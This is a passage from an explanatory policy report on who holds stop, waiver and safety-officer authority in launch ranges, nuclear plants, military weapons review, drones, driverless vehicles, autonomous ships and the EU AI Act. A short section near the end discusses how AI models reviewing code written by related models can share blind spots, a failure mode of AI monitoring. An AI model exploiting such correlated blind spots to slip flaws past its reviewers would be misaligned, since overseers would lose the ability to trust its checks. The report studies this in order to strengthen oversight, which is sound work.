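The combined role gives engineering knowledge to someone the crew will obey, so it deals well with a lack of knowledge in the control room. It deals rather badly with a shared mistake, because it removes the person whose main job was to question the crew's conclusions. If the shift supervisor misunderstands an accident, as the crew did at Three Mile Island, the supervisor now has to notice the error while giving orders based on it.

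Operators and their supervisors can also fail together. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Every shift had licensed operators and a supervisor, but the practice ended only when an outside body with the authority to stop the plant stepped in.

Reactor designers now hope to rely on operators much less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a new licensing route, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). The NRC expects Part 53 to make licensing "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective" without giving safety a lower priority. Companies can choose it over the older rules.

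Part 53 creates a category of plants called *self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. These plants may use *generally licensed reactor operators* instead of operators whom the commission licenses individually. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes this as reducing the need for operator licensing at each site. Other applicants can propose their own number of licensed operators and support it with analyses, according to the law firm K&L Gates. Part 53 also permits automatic *load following*, in which a plant changes its output in response to outside signals, provided the company takes appropriate measures.

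Under Part 53, even a self-reliant plant has operators, but the company may not count on them when it argues that the design is safe. The commission used to depend heavily on examining each person who might have to act in an accident. For these plants, it depends more on reviewing the company's claim that nobody will have to act, a change that resembles the one in rocketry. A mistake in the company's claim could affect every reactor built to the same design.

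### The US Navy's weapon safety board

Armed forces find it harder to separate safety from output, because their commanders accept some danger to their own people as part of the job. The US Navy's main safety board for weapons grew out of two fires on aircraft carriers. In October 1966 a mishandled flare started a fire on the *Oriskany* that killed 44 people. In July 1967 a rocket accidentally fired across the deck of the *Forrestal* hit a loaded aircraft, and the fire and exploding bombs killed 134.

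To prevent an accidental firing, the *Forrestal* crew were supposed to leave each rocket's electrical cable unplugged until the aircraft was ready to launch, and to keep a safety pin in the launcher. A group of officers on the ship had agreed to let crews plug in the cables early, which seemed acceptable as long as the pins were in. But crews were also pulling the pins early. Either shortcut might have been harmless alone, but nobody with a view of the whole system had approved using both.

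The Navy formed its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board in 1967, after investigators recommended an independent review. A team developing a weapon must show the board its hazard analyses and tests, and the board records findings for the team to resolve before the weapon goes to the fleet. The board also reviews how people will store, handle and use the weapon, which is where the *Forrestal*'s protections failed. The Army and Air Force have similar boards.

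The board can withhold its agreement, but officials in the buying chain make the final decision on risk. Under the military's system-safety standard, they formally accept whatever risk remains, and a more serious risk needs a more senior official's signature. The board is part of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys ships and weapons. It is separate from the team developing a particular weapon, but shares senior managers with much of the Navy's buying organisation.

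### Britain's duty holders

Britain made commanders personally answerable for safety and put an independent regulator over them. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why. His Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, concentrated on the aircraft's *safety case*, the document meant to show, with evidence, that it was safe to fly.

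Three organisations shared responsibility for the safety case, so each could point to another. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it, a project team in the Ministry of Defence managed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that they had treated it as paperwork because everyone assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years' service must be safe. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open", and QinetiQ had not checked the work properly.

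The ministry responded by naming *aviation duty holders* at three levels, roughly the commander of an air station, a more senior operational commander and the head of the service. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life from flying under their command. They must reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and if the remaining risk is too high for them to accept, they must pass the decision up or stop flying. A separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010. It writes the rules, decides on waivers from them and inspects the services. It now belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which is outside the services' chain of command.

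A duty holder is a supervisor in this report's sense, because they must also get the aircraft flying. The arrangement therefore keeps the conflict that economists warn about, but makes it obvious who must answer for an accident. It also depends on duty holders having the means to act. A station commander who is accountable for a worn fuel pipe may not control the money to replace it, and can then only ground the aircraft or refer the problem to someone more senior. The regulator helps because it does not need the aircraft to fly, but it sees much less of daily operations than the commander.

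### Who approves an autonomous weapon?

The US military's approval process for autonomous weapons works more like a committee with vetoes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Many of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before *fielding*, or putting them into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

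Before development, the three officials must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, or else stop or request more instructions. Before fielding, the officials must verify that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against possible enemy countermeasures, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A later change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review if it is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval.

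Each official can block a weapon by refusing approval, and none belongs to the team building it. But they are less independent than the imagined fleet's safety officer, because the research and acquisition offices exist partly to produce weapons, and all the reviewers serve a department that aims to win wars. The director of operational testing evaluates whether major weapons have met the testing standards, but is not one of the officials who must approve them.

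The directive exempts several uses from this senior review, including *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts certain weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles, as long as an operator supervises and can step in. These exemptions make sense when a missile will arrive in seconds, because a committee would take months. The exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

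Because of the exemptions, a weapon's classification also determines who has to approve it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously but are used semi-autonomously because of military policy. It gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks, or whether that would count as selecting its own targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that software which combines sensor data and chooses what to strike may matter more than the drone that delivers the explosive, and argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right.

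The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and any one of the reviewing officials may request a waiver. An official who wants a weapon could go to the deputy secretary after two colleagues have refused, although the deputy secretary would presumably ask why they had. An emergency route is reasonable in a war, but it is the part of the directive that most needs outside scrutiny, and the public can see little of how the Pentagon uses it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. Congress has since enacted a section on the notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense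 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one, although the deadline passed in early September. A week after the order, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would protect people if the update sped up fielding or shortened testing. But an official who helped write the previous administration's policies told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

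The memorandum already addresses one kind of stop authority by directing national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing its software during a battle because a supplier objects to the war. It also means a developer who discovers a dangerous fault in its own model would have to persuade the government to switch it off.

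The table compares who holds these powers in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can stop | Who can waive | Who each reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket range with a safety officer | The officer, during flight | The range commander for range rules; the FAA for its licence rules | The officer to the range commander; the launch team to its own company or agency |
| Launch company under section 450.103 | The mission director, by withholding approval; the rule gives the safety official no veto | The FAA | The safety official has direct access to the mission director; the section sets no line above that |
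| Autonomous flight termination | The onboard computers, under rules approved before launch | The range commander or the FAA before launch; nobody in flight | The rule writers usually to the launch company; outside approvers to the range or the FAA |
| Conventional US nuclear plant | Reactor operators, their seniors and the automatic protection system; the NRC by order | The NRC; a senior operator in an emergency | Operators to the shift supervisor, who reports to plant management; a separate technical advisor advises the supervisor |
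| US Navy weapon safety board | The board can withhold its agreement before a weapon reaches the fleet | Officials in the buying chain accept the remaining risk | The board to the Naval Sea Systems Command; developers to the buying chain |
| British military aviation | Duty holders, for flying under their command; the regulator by withdrawing approvals | The regulator, for its own rules | Duty holders up to the head of their service; the regulator to the Defence Safety Authority |
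| Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Any of the three reviewers, before development or fielding; in use, commanders, and operators where the design lets them intervene | The deputy secretary of defense, for urgent military need | Reviewers to the department's leadership; operators to their military commanders |

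## What roles do the rules for driverless vehicles, drones and ships require?

US law requires a launch company to appoint a safety official but gives the official no veto. Rules for driverless vehicles, drones and ships mostly start instead from the question of who replaces the driver, pilot or captain. They usually require someone to watch the machine or respond to its requests for help, and a manager or company to be responsible for the whole operation. Few require anyone to challenge that manager. Job titles also vary, so a "supervisor" may run a fleet in one country and respond to a car's requests for help in another.

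### The two posts in the US drone proposal

The pilot of a small commercial drone in the United States normally has to keep it in sight. Companies that want to fly farther have relied on a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions", according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a standard set of rules for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). It would cover deliveries, crop spraying, surveying and some other work at or below 400 feet, with drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load.

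The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two posts. *Flight coordinators* directly oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, which makes them operators in this report's sense. The *operations supervisor* is responsible for overall safety and security, and must make sure that flights comply with the rules and staff have the right training. Neither post requires a pilot certificate. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes this as moving responsibility for safety from the individual remote pilot to the company.

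DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning from the proposal. The agency argues that the pilot's role is shrinking as drones become more autonomous, and that the industry relies on technology partly because nobody on board can keep the flight safe. This is a fair reason not to require cockpit skills, but it doesn't settle what the people on the ground need to know.

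A flight coordinator would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drone directly, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, which reports that industry groups objected to losing traditional pilot control. Some flights may have no coordinator, because a company would have to designate one only where the manufacturer's operating instructions call for it, according to NBAA (2025), a trade association for business aviation. Those instructions would also set how many drones each coordinator may handle, so the manufacturer would decide much of the staffing before any customer bought a drone.

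TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, objects in its letter *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025) to how little experience a coordinator would need. The proposal asks for five supervised hours, whereas airline and charter pilots, according to TTD, need at least 25 hours on revenue flights with a check pilot. The two figures are hard to compare because the jobs are so different. TTD's other complaint, that the five hours need not include a real operation, seems stronger, because a coordinator could already be in charge when first dealing with gusty wind or a dog in a customer's garden.

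### One supervisor for both deliveries and safety

Suppose the imagined delivery company swaps its vans for 100 drones. The wind is close to the permitted limit and 400 parcels are late. The proposed text, quoted in Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, makes the operations supervisor "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the company's drones. Pilot Institute, a training company, compares the post to a chief of operations and says it covers flight logistics. The person who must clear the parcels therefore also decides whether the wind is too strong to fly, which is the combination of tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives reason to avoid.

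Combining the tasks at least makes clear who is in charge, as it does with Britain's military duty holders. But duty holders must refer intolerable risks to their superiors, whereas the FAA would let the company decide even whether its operations supervisor is qualified by training, experience or expertise.

NBAA considers this too loose. It warns in its letter that Part 108 could leave companies without aviation expertise among their key managers or a clear structure of accountability. It also asks the FAA to drop several burdens on its members that already fly drones, so it is not an obvious advocate of extra rules. But it asks only for minimum qualifications, which would help a supervisor understand the wind forecast but would not remove the pressure to deliver late parcels.

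### What a safety management system adds

Under the proposal, companies with smaller or simpler operations would need a *permit*. The rest, whose work is riskier, would need a *certificate*, which involves closer FAA review and a *safety management system*, a set of company-wide procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking whether the remedy worked. The existing aviation requirements for these systems are in the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 CFR Part 5*), and cover safety policy, risk management, monitoring, and training and communication.

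For the drones, the company would have to identify gusts as a hazard, choose a wind limit and track how many drones landed badly in winds near that limit. If bad landings increased, it would have to reconsider the limit. Part 5 also requires a confidential way for employees to report hazards, so a flight coordinator could report that the supervisor keeps flying in marginal wind. The supervisor still decides whether to fly, but these procedures create a record that makes a bad decision harder to hide.

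The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel* also requires a company to identify an *accountable executive* above the supervisor. This person has final authority over operations, controls their money and staff, and is ultimately responsible for safety performance. The executive can therefore fund safety improvements such as better wind sensors, but is also responsible for the company's revenue, so the conflict between output and safety moves up to the executive.

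Companies have a lot of freedom below that level. The Code of Federal Regulations makes each manager responsible for hazard identification and risk controls in their own area, and requires the company to name the levels of management that may accept a risk. The delivery company could name the operations supervisor. Part 5 also requires the executive to designate managers who coordinate the safety management system and report on its performance, but they may also do operational work. A company could give this job to an independent safety officer or to the person who schedules the flights.

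The FAA proposes to require a safety management system only for certificate holders, so many companies would not need one. A permit for package delivery would allow up to 100 drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds, according to Pilot Institute. The imagined company could therefore fly its whole fleet over quiet suburbs without a safety management system. It would need a certificate to fly within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people. Nilsson notes that a certificate holder who performs every function alone would still be exempt from several of the system's requirements. That exemption is sensible, because confidential reporting serves no purpose when only one person is involved.

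The FAA requires airlines to separate these roles more. They must have a full-time director of safety as well as a full-time director of operations, according to the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*. For charter companies and other smaller carriers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* lists a director of operations, a director of maintenance and a chief pilot, but no director of safety. The drone proposal is closer to the charter rule. That seems proportionate for one small delivery drone, but it is harder to justify for a large fleet, because a software fault could send every drone the wrong way on the same day.

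Companies do not yet know which version they will have to follow, because the two posts could still change in the final text. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA had reopened public comments in January, but only on rights of way and the devices aircraft use to broadcast their position.

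### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to let driverless vehicles operate in areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle must have a *technical supervision*, the Act's term for a person who can switch off the automated driving at any time and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. This person does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, so in this report's terms they are a remote assistant with stop authority.

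If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only way past it would break a traffic rule, the vehicle stops in a safe position, suggests a way around the tree and sends the technical supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the suggestion only if it would not endanger road safety. The vehicle must then check the approved manoeuvre itself, and must refuse it and stay in a safe state if it would put people in danger. Either the supervisor or the vehicle can block the manoeuvre, so the arrangement resembles a two-person rule in which the vehicle takes the place of the second person.

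The act also requires the technical supervisor to switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, evaluate the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers after it has put itself in a safe state. A regulation from 2022 adds demanding qualifications for the supervisor, including technical training and a driving licence. The vehicle's *keeper*, usually the operating company, must maintain the vehicle, make sure that someone supervises it, and carry insurance that covers the technical supervisor.

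The act assigns separate duties to the manufacturer, and public authorities approve the vehicle and the area where it may run. But nobody inside the operating company has to be independent of its output. A technical supervisor who thinks the company should stop running vehicles in snow can switch off the vehicles in their care, but has no special right to take the question to the board.

### Britain's two responsible companies

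The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between organisations. An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel without anyone on board ready to take over, a company called a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The government would look first to the self-driving entity if a car misread a red light, but the operating company would have to explain why nobody noticed for an hour that a car had broken down across a tram line.

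This split resembles the one between an aircraft maker and an airline. It gives each company a reason to look for the other's mistakes. But one company can fill both roles, and a robotaxi firm that writes its own software probably will. The separation would then be only formal, unless the firm kept the two teams apart.

The act puts more weight on outside checks. The government can fine companies and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It can also appoint inspectors to investigate incidents, with the aim of reducing future risk rather than assigning blame. A company may have to nominate a person responsible for the safety information it supplies, who can be prosecuted if the information is false. This personal liability addresses Tirole's problem of hidden evidence fairly directly, but it covers what the company tells the government, not the decision to send out the cars. Ministers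 planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail about staff depends on regulations made under the act.

### Who regulates remote staff in the United States?

American states have traditionally licensed drivers, while the federal government has regulated vehicles. A remote assistant, who responds when a car needs help, fits neither category well. Federal regulators require companies to report certain crashes and can seek a recall when software is defective, but their vehicle-safety standards do not set licensing requirements for remote assistants or define their job.

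California's 2018 regulations for testing driverless vehicles define a *remote operator* as someone outside the driver's seat who holds the right class of driving licence, engages and monitors the vehicle, and can talk to anyone inside. The definition allows, but does not require, the remote operator to be able to drive or stop the vehicle. Companies testing without a driver must train remote operators and maintain a communication link to the vehicle. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed revised rules that distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, which is closer to how robotaxi companies organise the work.

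A separate California law gives some power to people outside the company. From July 2026, emergency officials can send a message that requires a company to direct its vehicles, within two minutes, to leave or avoid an area. Companies must also provide officials near a vehicle with a voice link to a remote human. The law would not have helped a school district in Austin's position, because a school district is not an emergency service and its concern was about every school day.

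### Does a remote assistant have safety duties?

The industry holds that the automated system drives and the remote assistant merely helps. Koopman traces this view to a 2023 best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of technology companies. According to the document, remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT". The DDT, or dynamic driving task, is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. Koopman says companies use this position to justify employing remote assistants overseas and to resist rules that would treat assistants like drivers.

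The industry's position has some merit. The vehicle continues to steer and brake while it waits for an answer, and Waymo has said that its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestion. If the car can detect a dangerous answer, a mistake by the assistant causes only a delay. An ordinary driving licence also tests skills that an assistant hardly uses, so holding one may not make someone better at identifying a school bus on a video feed.

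Koopman replies that identifying an object or reading a traffic signal is part of the driving task. The Austin incident supports him, because software that needed help with a school bus was unlikely to detect a wrong answer. A car's ability to reject suggestions protects people only when the car has information that the assistant lacks.

Much of the dispute is about who pays after an accident. If an assistant's wrong answer leads a car to hit a cyclist, and the assistant had no duty of care, the cyclist may have to prove that the software was defective, which could require expensive experts and access to the company's code. A claim that an employee carelessly pressed "No" is much simpler. Koopman argues that the victim should not have to separate human error from product defects, and that the companies involved should settle this among themselves. He calls saying that the computer is responsible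 "accountability laundering", since a computer is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care.

Giving assistants a duty could make them scapegoats, especially if the company shows them poor video and expects an answer within seconds. Koopman acknowledges this risk and wants any blame to reflect human limits and the design of the job. He would let states regulate each role according to the work it involves, rather than treat every assistant as a driver. Germany already takes a similar approach. Its technical supervisor is not the driver but has defined duties, and the vehicle keeper's insurance covers the supervisor's mistakes. The German rules support Koopman's view that the law can give assistants some responsibility without treating them all as drivers.

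### A ship's master in an office

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has developed a code for *maritime autonomous surface ships*, which range from crewed ships with some automated functions to ships with nobody on board. It planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, followed by a binding one that would take effect in 2032.

The countries working on the code agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, however little the master has to do. The master may be ashore, depending on the technology and on whether anyone is aboard, but must have the means to intervene. A *remote operations centre* is a place away from the ship where people can control some or all of its functions. Different masters and centres may take over during a voyage, but only one master and one centre can be responsible at any time. A ship could leave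 Rotterdam under a European centre and arrive in Singapore under an Asian one, provided that both centres always know which of them is responsible for it.

A ship's master is a supervisor rather than a safety officer, because the master is responsible for completing the voyage. But maritime law protects the master's judgement unusually well. Under the main international convention on safety at sea, neither the owner nor the company chartering the ship may prevent the master from making a decision the master considers necessary for safety. The summaries of the US drone proposal include no similar protection for the operations supervisor.

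A master's legal right to refuse would be the same in an office ashore, but it may offer less protection. A master on board is in danger if the ship sinks, and so has a personal reason to avoid a storm. A master ashore does not share that danger and would have less personal reason to refuse. The master may also work near the manager who wants the cargo delivered on time.

The International Safety Management Code, which is binding on most large ships in international trade, requires the company to appoint a *designated person ashore* who can raise safety concerns directly with the highest level of management. This person monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure it has enough resources and support. The code also calls for internal auditors to be independent of the area they audit, unless the company is too small for that. It does not forbid the designated person from having other duties,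 so a company can weaken the role by giving it to a busy fleet manager.

The code for autonomous ships supplements the existing conventions, so a large cargo ship with a remote master would still come under the designated-person rule. That rule is designed for a crew at sea who need a link to managers on land. If everyone is on land, the designated person may be useful mainly as someone who can disagree with the remote operations centre.

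### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides oversight between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, biometric identification and parts of critical infrastructure. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, drones or marine equipment, because the EU has separate approval laws for those products. The act still matters to the products' manufacturers because the EU must take its requirements into account when writing further rules under those laws.

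The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice signs of malfunction, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If the deployer has reason to believe the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

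Oversight requires both software that people can understand and stop, and staff with the authority to intervene. A recruitment firm could buy software with a working stop button but tell its staff never to press it, or it could give an employee full authority over software whose rankings nobody can interpret. The act addresses both failures, but it does not prevent the firm from assigning oversight of the rankings to a manager who must fill 50 jobs by Friday.

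The act has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks an office door. EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

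The explanatory text at the start of the act allows the two people to come from the same organisation, and one may be the person using the system. Neither is required to consider whether the camera should be there.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For the listed uses, such as recruitment and biometrics, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

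### Which rules require a separate safety officer?

Of these regimes, only the airline rules plainly require one senior manager for safety and another for operations. The shipping rules come fairly close by requiring a designated person. The rest rely on a regulator outside the company and a named person or firm inside it that is responsible for both the work and its safety.

| Regime | Who watches the machine or answers it | Who answers for the operation | Separate safety officer? |
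|---|---|---|---|
| US drones under a Part 108 permit (proposed) | Flight coordinator, where the manufacturer's instructions call for one | Operations supervisor | No |
| US drones under a Part 108 certificate (proposed) | The same | Operations supervisor, under an accountable executive | No, but a safety management system |
| US airlines | Pilots | Director of operations, under an accountable executive | Yes, a full-time director of safety |
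| German driverless vehicles | Technical supervisor | The vehicle's keeper | No |
| British driverless vehicles | Staff of the licensed operating company | That company for the journey; the self-driving entity for the driving | No; detailed staff rules depend on regulations |
| California driverless testing (2018 rules) | Remote operator | The company holding the permit | No |
| Autonomous ships | Master and staff of the remote operations centre | Master for the ship; the company for its management | Partly, through the designated person ashore |
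| High-risk uses under the EU AI Act | People whom the deployer chooses | Deployer for use; provider for design | No |

A regulator learns about the fleet from reports, inspections and accidents, so it rarely knows at the time that the wind is rising while parcels are running late. Companies under the other regimes are free to appoint a safety officer who knows about such conditions as they arise, and a regulator with licensing powers could make that a condition of approval.

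## What makes a safety officer independent?

A safety officer is independent only if the people under review do not control the officer's reporting line, budget, incentives or information. A company can use the label without meeting these conditions, but a board or regulator can check each one. The table lists questions they might ask at the imagined delivery company.

| Question | Worrying answer | Better answer |
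|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the officer, and who can dismiss them? | The director who runs deliveries | The board, which must give its reasons in writing |
| Who sets the officer's pay? | The same director, with a bonus for on-time parcels | The board, as a fixed salary |
| Who controls the officer's budget? | The operations department, which can cancel tests in a bad month | The board, which sets it a year ahead |
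| What data does the officer see? | A weekly summary from the control room | Video and logs directly from the vans |
| Can the officer stop the vans? | Only by persuading the shift supervisor | Yes, at once, and they stay put until the officer agrees |
| Can the officer refuse a waiver? | Yes, but the supervisor can overrule the refusal | Yes, and only the board can overrule it, in writing |

The rules for dismissing a safety officer probably matter more to independence than the rules for appointing one, because an officer has reason to think about dismissal before every unwelcome report. Under European data-protection law, companies that must have a data protection officer may not dismiss or penalise that person for doing the job, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. A delivery company could write the same protection into a safety officer's contract.

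A safety officer's access to data is easy to overlook, but stop authority is of little use to an officer who sees only the control room's summaries. An officer with live video but no stop authority may take the blame for an accident they predicted. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

The board can use the company's records to check whether the safety officer is as independent as the organisation chart suggests. It can find out when the officer last refused a waiver, and whether the van then stayed in the depot. If the officer has never refused one, the company may be very careful, or the officer may have learned that refusing is pointless.

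### How technical standards grade independence

Engineering standards require more independence as the possible harm grows. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, requires an assessor to judge whether the system is safe enough. If a failure could cause only minor injury, the assessor may be an *independent person*, who has no direct responsibility for the work. If it could kill several people, the assessor must come from at least an *independent department*. If it could kill very many, the assessor must come from an *independent organisation*, with separate management and resources.

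In the middle of this scale, the standard allows two grades of independence and favours the higher one when the design is complex or new. A driverless van that could hit a bus queue would need an assessor from at least a separate department, and preferably from a separate organisation because the van is new. A large firm's own staff can count as a separate organisation if their management and resources are separate.

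ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. It rates hazards from A, the mildest, to D. It also sets levels of independence for *confirmation measures*, which are reviews of key safety documents, audits of the process and an overall safety assessment. At level I0, the check is only recommended. At I1, the reviewer must be a different person from the author. At I2, the reviewer must also have a different direct superior. At I3, the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and the authority to release the product. The overall assessment requires I2 for a hazard rated C and I3 for one rated D.

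The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the rating. This makes sense because the analysis produces the rating, so a team that approved its own analysis could underrate a hazard and avoid the stricter checks later.

Railways often use an *independent safety assessor* to examine the safety evidence for a new train or signalling system. Under the European Union's common safety method, a company planning a significant change must appoint an independent assessment body, which reports on how well the company has managed the risks. The company can disagree with the report if it documents its reasons, but it may still need a regulator's authorisation to put the change into service. The assessor is outside the project, but the company proposing the change chooses and normally pays the assessor.

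IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and other systems, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Checkers are technically independent if they did not develop the system and form their own understanding of it. They are managerially independent if they choose what to examine and can report without the developers' approval, and financially independent if the developers cannot cut their budget. A company can use these distinctions to identify which kind of independence its safety officer lacks. For example, an officer who is an expert on brakes and reports to the board may still lack financial independence because the operations department pays for the test track.

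US nuclear rules require quality-assurance staff to have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. These staff must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", as an NRC presentation quotes the rule. The eCFR has a nearly identical clause for the storage of spent nuclear fuel.

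An inspector would struggle to decide what counts as "sufficient". The nuclear industry's NQA-1 standard is more concrete. According to a text from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Energy Department sites, quality staff must be able to ensure that further use or installation of a defective item is controlled until someone has resolved the defect. That gives them something close to stop authority over a single item, such as a valve, though not necessarily over the whole plant.

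In July 2026, the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative to its 1970 quality rule. It would scale quality requirements to the risk and end the NRC's oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency hoped to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the NRC oversees suppliers less, a plant's own quality staff and their independence from the construction schedule will matter more.

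### Separate departments with the same blind spots

A checker can meet all these requirements and still make the same mistakes as the people under review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) raises this problem for software that some AI models write and others check. Two organisations with separate managers and budgets would satisfy IEEE 1012, but they could still overlook the same flaws if they license the same model, or models trained on much the same public code.

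Ghanem expresses the problem as a formula:

share of cases in which a flaw escapes = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same cases where the builder tends to make them. Suppose 10% of driving situations are hard. The van's software goes wrong in 55% of hard situations and 5% of easy ones, and the reviewer misses its errors at the same rates. Each then fails 10% of the time on average. If their failures were unrelated, an error would escape in 10% × 10% = 1% of situations. Instead, errors escape in 55% × 55% of hard situations and 5% × 5% of easy ones, which is 3.25% of all situations and more than three times the rate for unrelated failures.

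Human teams can also make the same mistakes when they work independently. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The idea that models from one family fail together when they build, defend and test software is still a hypothesis, as Ghanem acknowledges. A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults from elsewhere and checking whether they miss its own engineers' faults more often. If they do, the company needs a different kind of check, such as a mathematical proof or a conventional code analyser.

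### Who pays the pollution auditor?

The best evidence on financial independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Control plants in a later experiment paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of the work, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the samples.

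*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. About half of the 473 plants studied, chosen at random, had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these *back-checks* earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

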